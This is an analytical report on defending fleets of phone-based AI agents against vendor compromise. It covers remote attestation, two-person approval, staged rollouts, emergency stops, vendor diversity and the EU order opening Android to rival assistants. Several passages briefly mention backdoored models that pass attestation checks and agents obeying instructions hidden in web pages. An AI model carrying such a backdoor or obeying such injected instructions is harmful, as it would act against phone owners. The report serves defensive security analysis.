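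This works well against one dishonest employee, because Google's procedures prevent any one person from changing Borg Prime or the key store. It works less well if the compromise comes from the company itself. The auditors concluded that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue tokens to an altered server. They considered this unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips. The relays would make it harder to single out one user, although a screenshot often shows the owner's name, but they would not protect a whole fleet.

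Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The audit did not cover the phone apps that use the service, so a malicious update to one of those apps could remove the checks without contradicting the auditors' findings. One function reported success even if no attestation check had succeeded. This should not happen in normal use, but the auditors advised Google to make the function fail instead. At the time, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

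Gemini's screen automation probably did not use Private AI Compute at launch. Google names Private AI Compute as protection for features that offer help unprompted, such as Magic Cue. According to text that Android Authority found in the Google app before the launch, trained reviewers look at screenshots from screen automation if the owner has left the Keep Activity setting on. Such review is hard to reconcile with a system whose data not even Google can see. When later asked which features run on the phone and which in the cloud, Google told reporters only that it would use whatever combination worked best while remaining private and secure, according to Techlicious.

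#### Doubao's cloud

ByteDance's December 2025 white paper describes confidential computing as already in use for key cloud services, and remote attestation as a longer-term aim. It presents attestation as a way to demonstrate that nobody can access users' sensitive data, so the emphasis is again on privacy.

By September 2026 ByteDance had apparently made progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had given Doubao's phone assistant the highest of five grades in a test of confidential computing. The test's 15 parts included transparency logs and remote attestation on the phone and in the cloud. According to IT之家, information about the user's operations is decrypted only in a cloud environment that has passed verification. IT之家 also mentioned integrity checks during processing.

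This suggests that Doubao's protection covers the integrity of actions as well as privacy, and that it may extend to screen automation, which *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) describes as a beta feature of the same assistant. But a grade is weaker evidence than a published audit. It doesn't show whether the phone itself refuses an unlisted server, or whether anyone outside ByteDance and the institute can read the log. If ByteDance alone controls the list of approved software, an intruder with access to the list could add a malicious version that would pass every check.

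#### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system that comes closer to what a phone agent would need. Omega runs agents and their model in protected memory on the main processor and the graphics processor. Its attestation covers the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuning and the policy that limits what the agent may do. The user can receive a signed report linking each result to the request, the model and the policy, along with a record of the agent's actions that reveals any tampering.

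Omega is designed to protect privacy and integrity even if an attacker controls the cloud provider's machines. A separate component checks each request to an outside tool against a policy, in which a user could, for example, allow one purchase per task or require approval for every transfer. The researchers used an automated prover to verify that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system, assuming the hardware works correctly.

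They measured the time per step on web-browsing tasks:

| Compared with | Omega's time per step |
|---|---|
| A separate protected virtual machine for each agent | 5–20% shorter |
| Ordinary virtual machines | 7% longer on average |
| Ordinary containers, which isolate programs less strictly | 36% longer on average |

These figures leave out the time needed for attestation. Checking the platform, the model and the agent took 8.3, 15.6 and 1.6 seconds, about 25 seconds in all, but a vendor can do this in advance and reuse the results. Attesting each input and output took about 0.2 seconds. In a phone task with 20 steps, that would add

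20 × 0.2 = 4 seconds

which is small beside the 40 seconds that Android's own waiting times can add to such a task. The prototype also lacked one of the planned layers of isolation. The researchers estimated that it would add less than 0.1 percent to the running time.

Omega doesn't cover screen automation. Its policies apply to named functions such as "transfer", and a phone agent's request to tap a point on the screen has no such name. A vendor could run the agent's model in Omega to protect its replies from intruders, but a bare tap would be as hard for the policy checker to assess as it is for checks on the phone.

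#### Attesting the phone instead

If the phone runs the model itself, there is no cloud backend to take over. *AgenTEE*, the system for isolated compartments on Arm chips, reverses the direction of attestation: the phone proves to the vendor that it will keep the model secret. Abdollahi and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5.15 percent, using a prototype board because no commercial hardware had the required Arm feature. Moving the model onto the phone would still leave the owner exposed to malicious model and software updates, and the attestation would give assurance only to the vendor.

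### What attestation cannot prove

Attestation proves which program is running, but that program can still be harmful. The approved software may have a flaw that lets an intruder take control after the hardware has measured it. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has checked it, and they don't try to defend against a later compromise.

The limit matters more for models than for ordinary programs, because engineers can't read weights as they read code. A model with a backdoor has a hash like any other model, and the server will report the correct hash to every phone. If the vendor approved the model without finding the backdoor, attestation guarantees that the phones get the approved model, including its backdoor.

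The log still has some value in this situation. An intruder can't switch one owner to a different model without using another hash, so the vendor and outside researchers can test the model everyone receives. If they later find a backdoor, the log shows when that model went into service. Owners have to rely on someone running those tests, and on the tests finding a trigger that the attacker chose to be hard to find.

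### Two-person approval

Intune's Multi Admin Approval feature provides the second approval that CISA recommended after the attack on Stryker. An administrator requests a wipe and gives a reason, and the command waits until someone in a designated group of approvers accepts it, so one stolen password is no longer enough to wipe devices.

The rule also has to cover creating administrators and changing the rule itself. The attackers who breached Stryker used one administrator's account to create another with the highest privileges. If they could have added the new account to the group of approvers, they could have approved their own request.

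A phone agent's vendor can't have people approve every action. If 8,000 phones are using the agent at once and each needs an action every five seconds, the servers send 1,600 actions per second. People can approve only the rarer changes that affect many phones, such as a new model, an edit to the standing instructions, or a task scheduled for more than a few hundred owners. Requiring approval for these changes would prevent an intruder with one employee's account from starting a task on the whole fleet. An intruder who could alter the servers' replies directly might still hijack tasks as owners started them, but would reach the phones more slowly.

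The vendor's servers also have to block unapproved changes. xAI had a review process for Grok's instructions, but someone got around it in May 2025. Getting around the process becomes much harder if the servers load only instructions that two people have signed, and attestation covers the program that checks the signatures. Owners still have to trust the second person to read the change, and to trust the vendor's management.

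### Staged rollout with an automatic halt

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release if the vendor notices the problem early, and automation speeds up detection. Suppose that on an average day one phone in 1,000 reports that the agent did something the owner hadn't asked for. In a first stage of 4,000 phones, the vendor would expect four reports a day. It could halt the release automatically if it received 12 in a day, which would happen by chance on fewer than one day in 1,000. A release that caused problems on one additional phone in 200 each day would produce about 24 daily reports and almost certainly trigger the halt.

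A staged rollout covers model and software updates, but not changes that an intruder makes directly to the backend's replies. It also misses a backdoor that triggers only after the rollout ends. The vendor usually runs the system that collects the reports and widens the release, so an intruder who controls that system can skip the stages or suppress the reports.

Phones could enforce the stages themselves. If each phone chose a random day in the week after a release appeared in the public log, about 57,000 phones in a fleet of 400,000 would install it on the first day, whatever instructions the vendor's servers sent. But urgent security fixes would also take a week to reach every phone. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, so phones still waiting for it would be more exposed. A vendor could shorten the wait for urgent releases by having an outside organisation sign them.

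### The emergency stop

If these defences fail, the vendor may want to disable the agent on every phone at once. ByteDance has come close to doing this. When WeChat began logging out M153 owners on 3 December 2025, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat that evening, according to 唐. It then restricted the assistant in finance, rewards and gaming apps (Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025)).

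ByteDance was responding to a dispute with app makers, not an attack, but its response shows that a vendor can remove an ability from a whole fleet of phones within hours. A stop that fast would have come too late for most of the devices in the Stryker attack, but it could help more against an intruder who had to wait for owners to start tasks.

A malicious version of the app can ignore the vendor's stop command, so to disable that version, the platform has to block the app or withdraw its permissions. According to Gemini's help page, owners can also stop a task themselves, but only if they notice it.

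The power to stop every agent is itself a central control. Someone who stole it could disable the agents during a disaster, or demand money to turn them back on. A government could order a vendor to use it in one region before a protest. The harm would be modest today, because most owners can still use their phones by hand. It would be much greater for people who can't easily do that, such as some blind owners, and it will grow if people come to depend on agents for work.

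Stryker's wipe command was also a safety measure, meant for lost devices, and it did so much damage because it could destroy data. An emergency stop for agents should therefore only be able to prevent the agent from acting. It should not delete anything, install anything or carry instructions for the agent. Restarting should require more approval than stopping, so that an intruder can't use the same access to undo the vendor's response.

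Dividing the power among several organisations reduces misuse but makes the stop less dependable. Suppose the vendor, the phone maker and the platform each have a 90 percent chance of responding within an hour, and a 2 percent chance of being compromised, all independently:

| Who has to agree | Chance of a stop within an hour | Chance that an attacker could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 5.9% |
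| Any two | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0008% |

A sensible compromise would let any one of the three companies stop the agents for a few hours but require two to extend the stop. A false alarm would then leave owners without the agent for only a few hours, and the response to a real attack would not have to wait for a second company's approval. On a Pixel, where Google fills all three roles, an outside organisation would have to provide the second approval.

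An intruder might also try to block the stop message. As a remedy modeled on The Update Framework's timestamps, the phone could require a fresh signed statement every hour confirming that the agent is safe to use, and suspend the agent if none arrived. Blocking messages would then stop the agent instead of keeping it running. A failure of the system that issues the statements would also stop the agent, so accidental outages would be more likely.

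The table below shows how well each defence works against an attacker who has one employee's access to the channel named at the top of each column. "Stops" means the attack fails before it does harm, and "slows" means it takes longer, reaches fewer phones or does less on each phone. The ratings assume that the vendor has fully built the defence and that nobody tampered with the software or model before its reviewers saw it.

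| Defence | Cloud backend | Model updates | Signed software updates | Whom owners still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several key-holders | No effect | Stops | Stops | The key-holders and whoever directs them |
| Public release log | No effect | Reveals afterwards | Reveals afterwards | People who read the log |
| Remote attestation with a public list | Stops | Reveals afterwards | No effect | The chip maker, and the vendor's approved software |
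| Two-person approval | Slows | Stops | Stops | The second approver |
| Staged rollout with automatic halt | No effect | Slows | Slows | Whoever runs the rollout |
| Activity record kept by the platform | Reveals afterwards | Reveals afterwards | Reveals afterwards | The platform |
| On-device policy enforcement by the platform | Slows | Slows | Slows | The platform |
| Emergency stop run by the vendor | Slows | Slows | No effect | The vendor |
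| Emergency stop run by the platform | Slows | Slows | Slows | The platform |

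## Does an agent vendor add risk, and would more vendors reduce it?

Phone owners already trust the company that maintains their operating system, because its updates can change almost anything on the phone. If an agent vendor adds no further risk, much of the concern about fleet-scale compromise is misplaced. If it does add risk, competition between vendors might at least limit how many phones each one controls. The answer matters to regulators because the European Union has ordered Google to let rival assistants operate apps on Android phones.

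### The argument that nothing is new

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A phone installs any correctly signed system update from its platform company or phone maker.
2. Such an update can read the screen, press buttons and alter every other program on the phone.
3. A phone agent can't do anything that such an update couldn't do.
4. Adding a phone agent therefore adds no risk.

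A version of it appears in the dispute over the EU's order. Timothy Nibeaudeau develops the Android app for Home Assistant, a home-automation program that would benefit from the order. In *A big win for Android interoperability* (2026), he replies to Google's security warnings that the capabilities already exist on people's phones and that Google's own services use them. In his view, the order changes only who decides which companies get access.

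All three premises are largely true, and an operating-system update can do much more than an agent. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the risk to a phone depends both on what someone could do to it and on how many organisations could do it, or could let an intruder do it. An agent vendor therefore adds risk even if it can do nothing that the operating-system vendor can't, because an intruder could then get in by compromising either company.

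If the platform has a yearly chance *p* of a compromise and the agent vendor has an independent chance *q*, the chance that at least one of them exposes the phone is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If each company independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.99 percent, so adding the second company almost doubles the risk. If the agent vendor is less careful and has a 3 percent chance, the total is about 4 percent, and most of it comes from the vendor.

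Compromising the platform is worse than compromising the agent, and this arithmetic doesn't account for that. Someone who controls the platform can remove every protection on the phone, while someone who controls only the agent may still face limits such as Computer Control's. The platform can also cut off a hijacked agent, and nothing on the phone has that power over a hijacked platform.

A compromised agent can be harder to investigate than a compromised system update. An update is a signed file that outsiders can keep and take apart. Kaspersky could trace the Keenadu backdoor through old versions of a tablet's firmware because those versions still existed. When a cloud backend chooses an agent's actions, there is no signed version to inspect, and the server can send different instructions to each phone. Investigators have to rely on records that the phone kept or that the vendor is willing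 to share.

Platform companies also use their servers to change how phones behave, for example by switching features on and off. But these switches select among functions already in the signed software, while an agent's backend can send a phone any series of taps.

Phones also contain dozens of apps from other companies, most with their own servers and updates. But Android normally confines each of these apps to its own data, whereas an agent vendor has permission to reach across apps.

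### When the platform supplies the agent

The argument that an agent vendor adds nothing new is much stronger for Gemini than for Doubao. Pixel owners already depended on Google, and Galaxy owners on Google and Samsung, so Gemini's task automation doesn't make them depend on another company. On the Doubao phones, ZTE could already change anything, but the agent also gives ByteDance power over other companies' apps.

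The argument isn't quite right even for Gemini, because an intruder breaks into particular systems, not a whole company. Before Gemini could operate apps, someone who took over its servers could read conversations and give false answers. The same intruder might now also be able to send taps to a shopping app, without access to the keys for Android updates. How much risk this adds depends on how well Google separates Gemini's servers from those keys, which outsiders can't easily judge.

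Google's security may well be stronger than a newer vendor's. It has long experience of protecting signing keys and has let outside auditors examine some of its AI servers. OpenAI, a likely rival on Android, had to replace signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who run Android's security work at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that other companies don't have the same incentives to keep people's phones safe. That is partly true, since people who lose money through a rival's agent may blame the phone. But the rival would lose customers too, and Google has a commercial reason to make the comparison.

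Relying on a single company also has a disadvantage that its security team can't remove, because on a Pixel the management that could misuse the agent also controls the platform's checks on it. An owner who wants to trust few companies would therefore choose a phone like the Pixel, while an owner who wants one company to check another would choose a phone whose agent and platform come from different companies.

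### The monoculture debate

A well-known source of the idea that more vendors would be safer is *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about Microsoft that Geer, Bace and five other security specialists published in September 2003. Over the previous year, worms had spread through Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's software ran on well over 90 percent of desktop computers, so nearly all of them had the same flaws, and one piece of malicious code could attack them all. *CyberInsecurity* compared this to a monoculture, a region that grows one crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

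They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Their proposals included making Microsoft publish its interface specifications and limiting any one operating system to half of the computers in a government or critical industry. A trade association that included several of Microsoft's competitors published the paper, which gave critics a reason to doubt the motives behind it but no reason to reject its argument.

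Applied to phone agents, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A compromise of one vendor reaches only the phones in that vendor's fleet.
2. If there are more vendors, each has a smaller fleet.
3. The vendors are about equally secure, and they fail independently of one another.
4. More vendors therefore make a very large compromise less likely.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later criticised the paper in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus programs, which is one reason worms never infected all of them. He also thought the paper had understated the drawbacks of variety, since one system secured by experts can be safer than two secured by people with less expertise. He added that two or three products provide very little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato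 in South America, and that an organisation using several products is open to attacks on each.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed a way to get variety without more products. Everyone would run the same software, but each computer would automatically randomize some internal details, such as where a program keeps things in memory. An attack that depends on those details would fail on most machines.

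Some of these objections are weaker when the threat is a compromised vendor rather than a worm. A worm has to exploit a flaw on each machine, so small differences between machines hinder it. A vendor's command arrives through a channel that the phone is designed to obey, so it works whatever firewall the owner has. Scrambling a program's memory layout doesn't help, because the attacker isn't exploiting a flaw in that program. The concern raised in the 2003 paper is therefore more justified for agent vendors than it was for Windows.

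Schneier's point about expertise applies fully here, because a new vendor has to protect its own servers, keys and models, and may do it badly.

Having many vendors can limit how many devices one failure affects, but disruption can still be widespread if the most important organisations rely on the same vendor. Most Windows computers escaped the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, largely because they used other companies' security software. The failure still caused widespread disruption because big organisations had tended to choose CrowdStrike.

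### One vendor or five

Invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that 100 million phones have an agent, and that each vendor has a 1 percent chance of a fleet-scale compromise each year. With one vendor, there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker gets all 100 million phones. The average loss is

0.01 × 100 million = 1 million phones a year

Now suppose that five vendors have 20 million phones each and fail independently. The chance that an attacker gets at least one fleet is

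1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

and the average loss is

5 × 0.01 × 20 million = 1 million phones a year

The average hasn't changed, but owners as a group now face smaller disasters almost five times as often, instead of a rare large one. To get every phone, an attacker would now have to compromise all five vendors in one year, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening.

Smaller vendors may have weaker security. If each has a 3 percent chance of being compromised each year, the yearly chance of losing control of at least 20 million phones rises to 14.1 percent, and the average loss rises to 3 million phones a year.

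The vendors may also depend on the same supplier. Suppose all five rent servers from one cloud host or build on one company's model, and each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of a failure there that exposes every phone. This risk adds little to the average loss, but it raises the chance of losing every phone to half of what it was with a single vendor.

| Arrangement | Chance per year of losing at least 20 million phones | Chance per year of losing all 100 million | Average loss per year |
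|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 million |
| Five vendors at 1% each | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 million |
| Five vendors at 3% each | 14.1% | About 1 in 41 million | 3 million |
| Five vendors at 3% each, with a shared supplier at 0.5% | 14.6% | 0.5% | 3.5 million |
| All five agents on every phone, at 1% each | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9 million |

#### Whether size makes the harm worse

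Whether five vendors are better than one depends on how the harm grows with the number of phones compromised. If an attacker steals $20 from each phone, the harm is proportional to that number. Dividing the phones among five equally secure vendors then leaves the average loss unchanged, and using five less secure vendors increases it.

Other harms grow faster than the number of compromised phones. Someone whose phone has failed can't borrow another if everyone else's has failed too, and a false message is more convincing if it comes from all of a person's relatives instead of one in five.

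As a rough model, suppose that the harm grows with the square of the number of phones, counted in millions. A single vendor then has an average harm of

0.01 × 100² = 100

on an arbitrary scale. Five vendors at 1 percent each score about 21, and five at 3 percent each score 67, so five weaker vendors are still better than one strong one. The balance tips only when each small vendor is more than about four times as likely to fail as the large one. But with the shared supplier, the score rises to 117, which is worse than having a single vendor.

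For spying, the number of phones an attacker controls matters less than whose they are. An attacker who wants one particular minister's messages has to compromise only that minister's agent vendor, however many phones it serves. An attacker who wants the messages of any one of five ministers benefits if they use five different agents, because compromising the least secure vendor is enough.

Smaller fleets may also attract fewer attacks. If a criminal can make $5 from each phone, a break-in that costs $200 million would be profitable against a fleet of 100 million phones but not against one of 20 million. Most break-ins cost far less than that, so splitting phones into smaller fleets deters criminals mainly when the vendors are already very hard to attack.

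#### How independent are the vendors?

Agent vendors are likely to rely on much of the same infrastructure and software. Many companies rent servers from the same few cloud hosts, and many build on models that others have trained. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that a backdoor in one of those models could pass to each agent built on it. Competing companies also download the same free software packages, which is how the attack on the Axios package reached OpenAI.

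Apple and Google, which run the two main phone platforms, announced a partnership over Gemini in January 2026. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, wants regulators to look into it on competition grounds. The partnership could also mean that one company's model affects phones on both platforms.

The platform is itself a shared component. If every agent on Android works through Computer Control, a flaw in Computer Control affects them all. Having separate companies also doesn't help much if they all run the same program. In 2021, attackers used the same flaws to break into Kaseya servers owned by different companies.

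#### Several agents on one phone

The comparison so far assumes that each owner has one agent. If owners install several, adding vendors increases the risk. When every phone has agents from five vendors, compromising any one of them exposes all 100 million phones. The chance of losing every phone is then 4.9 percent, almost five times as high as with a single vendor.

Few people would let five agents operate their apps. More likely, an owner who has already chosen "Always allow" for Gemini installs a rival and leaves both permissions on. If each vendor has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the risk to that phone rises from 1 to 1.99 percent. An owner who withdraws the old agent's permission when switching avoids the increase. Whether competition spreads the risk or adds to it therefore depends partly on how easily people can turn off an agent they no longer use.

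### What the EU has ordered

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission decided how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants. The decision applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on "gatekeepers", which are very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but it carries no fine and doesn't rule on whether Google has broken the law.

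The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must share. Screen automation is one of them, so rivals will be able to use Computer Control. Others include direct connections to apps, the data apps store on the phone, and the ability to run in the background. Google must provide free access, including on other manufacturers' Android phones, and can't require an assistant to be the phone's default. If Google improves one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals the improvement at the same time.

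Google has until 1 August 2027 to do nearly all of this, in the next major version of Android. It has another year to let a phone listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

The Commission's case is about competition. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have Google Android. Only Gemini can take actions across their apps in the way the decision describes, so a rival's assistant would be worse even if its model were better.

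Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gave a fuller version of this argument when the measures were still a draft. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other way to reach them. Google used to pay tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to undo the effects, mostly without success. She concludes that preventing a monopoly in AI assistants is far easier than breaking one up.

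Neither the Commission nor Scott Morton relies on the idea that more vendors would limit the damage from a compromise. The Commission comes closest when it mentions that users will be able to choose assistants with better privacy and security.

### Google's objections

Google's main complaint is that the decision gives deep access to apps that neither it nor a phone maker has vetted. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of agents that obey instructions hidden in a web page, and of scammers who talk people into granting permissions. They object to three parts of the decision in particular:

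- Any app can ask for a continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen, because the decision doesn't let Google vet apps for that feature.
- Where Google can vet apps, users must have a way to bypass the vetting, even for screen automation.
- Outside certifiers will be able to approve agents without Google's oversight.

The worry about a bypass is reasonable, because criminals already persuade people to turn on accessibility services for malware and could do the same with a new switch. That would compromise phones one at a time rather than a whole fleet, but an unvetted vendor could build a large fleet through such a switch, and its servers might be easy to break into.

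Google's security argument also serves its commercial interest, because every restriction on a rival assistant protects Gemini. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check each claim separately. Several of the twelve outside experts who signed Kleidermacher and Liderman's article have interests too, since they work for firms that test or certify products. One of these firms, NCC Group, audited Google's Private AI Compute. Apple also criticised the draft measures and openly described its own interest as a developer of operating systems. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, also thought the draft neglected the security risks of giving other companies system-level access.

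Nibeaudeau's experience suggests that closing a feature to outside apps can also weaken security. Phones that respond to "Hey Google" use a low-power chip that listens in an isolated process with no network connection. Google didn't let Home Assistant use that chip, so Home Assistant's app had to keep the microphone on constantly. This raised battery use from roughly 1 to 15 percent, and users had to trust the app not to send the audio anywhere.

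Similarly, developers of phone agents who can't use Computer Control have turned to accessibility services, which have no sessions and no list of target apps. Moving those agents to Computer Control would limit what an intruder in their vendors' servers could do. The EU's decision may therefore reduce the risk for phone owners who would have installed a rival agent anyway.

### Certification and suspension

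The Commission allows Google to set entry conditions for five of the 11 features because they are especially sensitive. These include screen automation, direct connections to apps and access to stored data. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, says that Google or a certifier it has approved decides whether an assistant qualifies. Google can revoke a certificate, and it also appoints the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend an assistant when Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm.

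These rules don't fit well with some of the criticism. Google would not review every approval by an outside certifier, but it would keep considerable oversight because it would choose the certifiers and could undo their decisions. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) went further than Google and claimed that the decision permits no checks or oversight of rival assistants, which is wrong for the five restricted features.

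Wolters Kluwer has the opposite complaint, that certification lets the gatekeeper, Google, control access again. The five restricted features are the ones a rival most needs, and Google would be judging its own competitors. The conditions are also vague. For example, an assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". There is no agreed test for adequate hardening, whereas an engineer can test whether a connection to Android works as documented. In a 2025 decision about Apple, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit.

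Both complaints have some merit. Somebody has to vet software that can operate a banking app, and the platform company knows the most about attacks on its phones. It also gains the most from a refusal. An independent certifier would reduce this conflict of interest, but by less if it depended on Google for the right to certify.

### What the decision would change for a compromised vendor

In a compromise affecting many phones, the power to suspend a vendor could matter more than certification. It would be an emergency stop that the vendor doesn't control, so an intruder in the vendor's systems couldn't block it. Gemini on a Pixel has no equivalent, since Google would have to suspend itself.

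Google may not be able to meet the conditions for a suspension quickly enough, though. The attackers at Stryker wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. In the first hour of an attack on an agent vendor, Google might have only a few hundred reports of odd behavior and no explanation. It is also unclear whether a vendor that has lost control of its servers is "engaging in" harmful practices, the phrase Wolters Kluwer quotes from the rule. If Google waits for certainty, the suspension will come too late, but acting on weak evidence means shutting down a competitor, perhaps by mistake. Wolters Kluwer notes that Android's existing malware scanner has a record of false alarms.

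Certification is a weaker protection against this kind of attack because it examines an assistant at one point in time, and the vendor's servers, model and instructions can all change the next day. The conditions that Wolters Kluwer quotes deal mostly with how well the assistant resists attack and whether its developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities. A condition aimed at vendor compromise might instead require several key-holders for each release, a public release log, or servers that can prove what they are running. Google could propose such conditions in its draft terms, but would have to apply them without discrimination.

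It is also uncertain how many vendors will use the new access. Daring Fireball expects that none of the major assistants will, because it will be available only on Android in the EU. It cites the precedent of Apple, which made it possible for other companies to use their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, though none has done so. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a different browser engine changes little for the user, while an assistant that can order dinner is noticeably more useful than one that can't. According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day.

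A few of the newcomers could differ from today's vendors. Home Assistant lets people run a voice assistant on their own equipment at home. If such an assistant could also operate apps, an intruder would have no central backend to take over, although the assistant's software updates would still come from one place. A volunteer project may find it hard to prove that its assistant has advanced reasoning capabilities, so whether such projects can qualify will depend partly on the certification terms.

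### The court case

Google challenged the decision on 28 September 2026 at the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26, a request to annul the decision in full or in part. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). The Commission says the measures contain robust safeguards.

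On the same day, Google challenged a separate order to share search data and asked the court to suspend it while the case is heard. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that interim measures are for cases with a risk of serious harm, such as the search-data order. No similar request concerning Android is publicly known. Unless the court intervenes, the certification dates and the August 2027 deadline still apply, and General Court cases often take longer than the time left before that deadline.

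The judges will have to decide how much access the Digital Markets Act requires and how far Google may restrict it to protect Android. Those questions concern competition and which companies should get access. A vendor that passes every test can still lose control of its servers later, and so can Google, but the outcome of the case will not depend on what that would do to people's phones.
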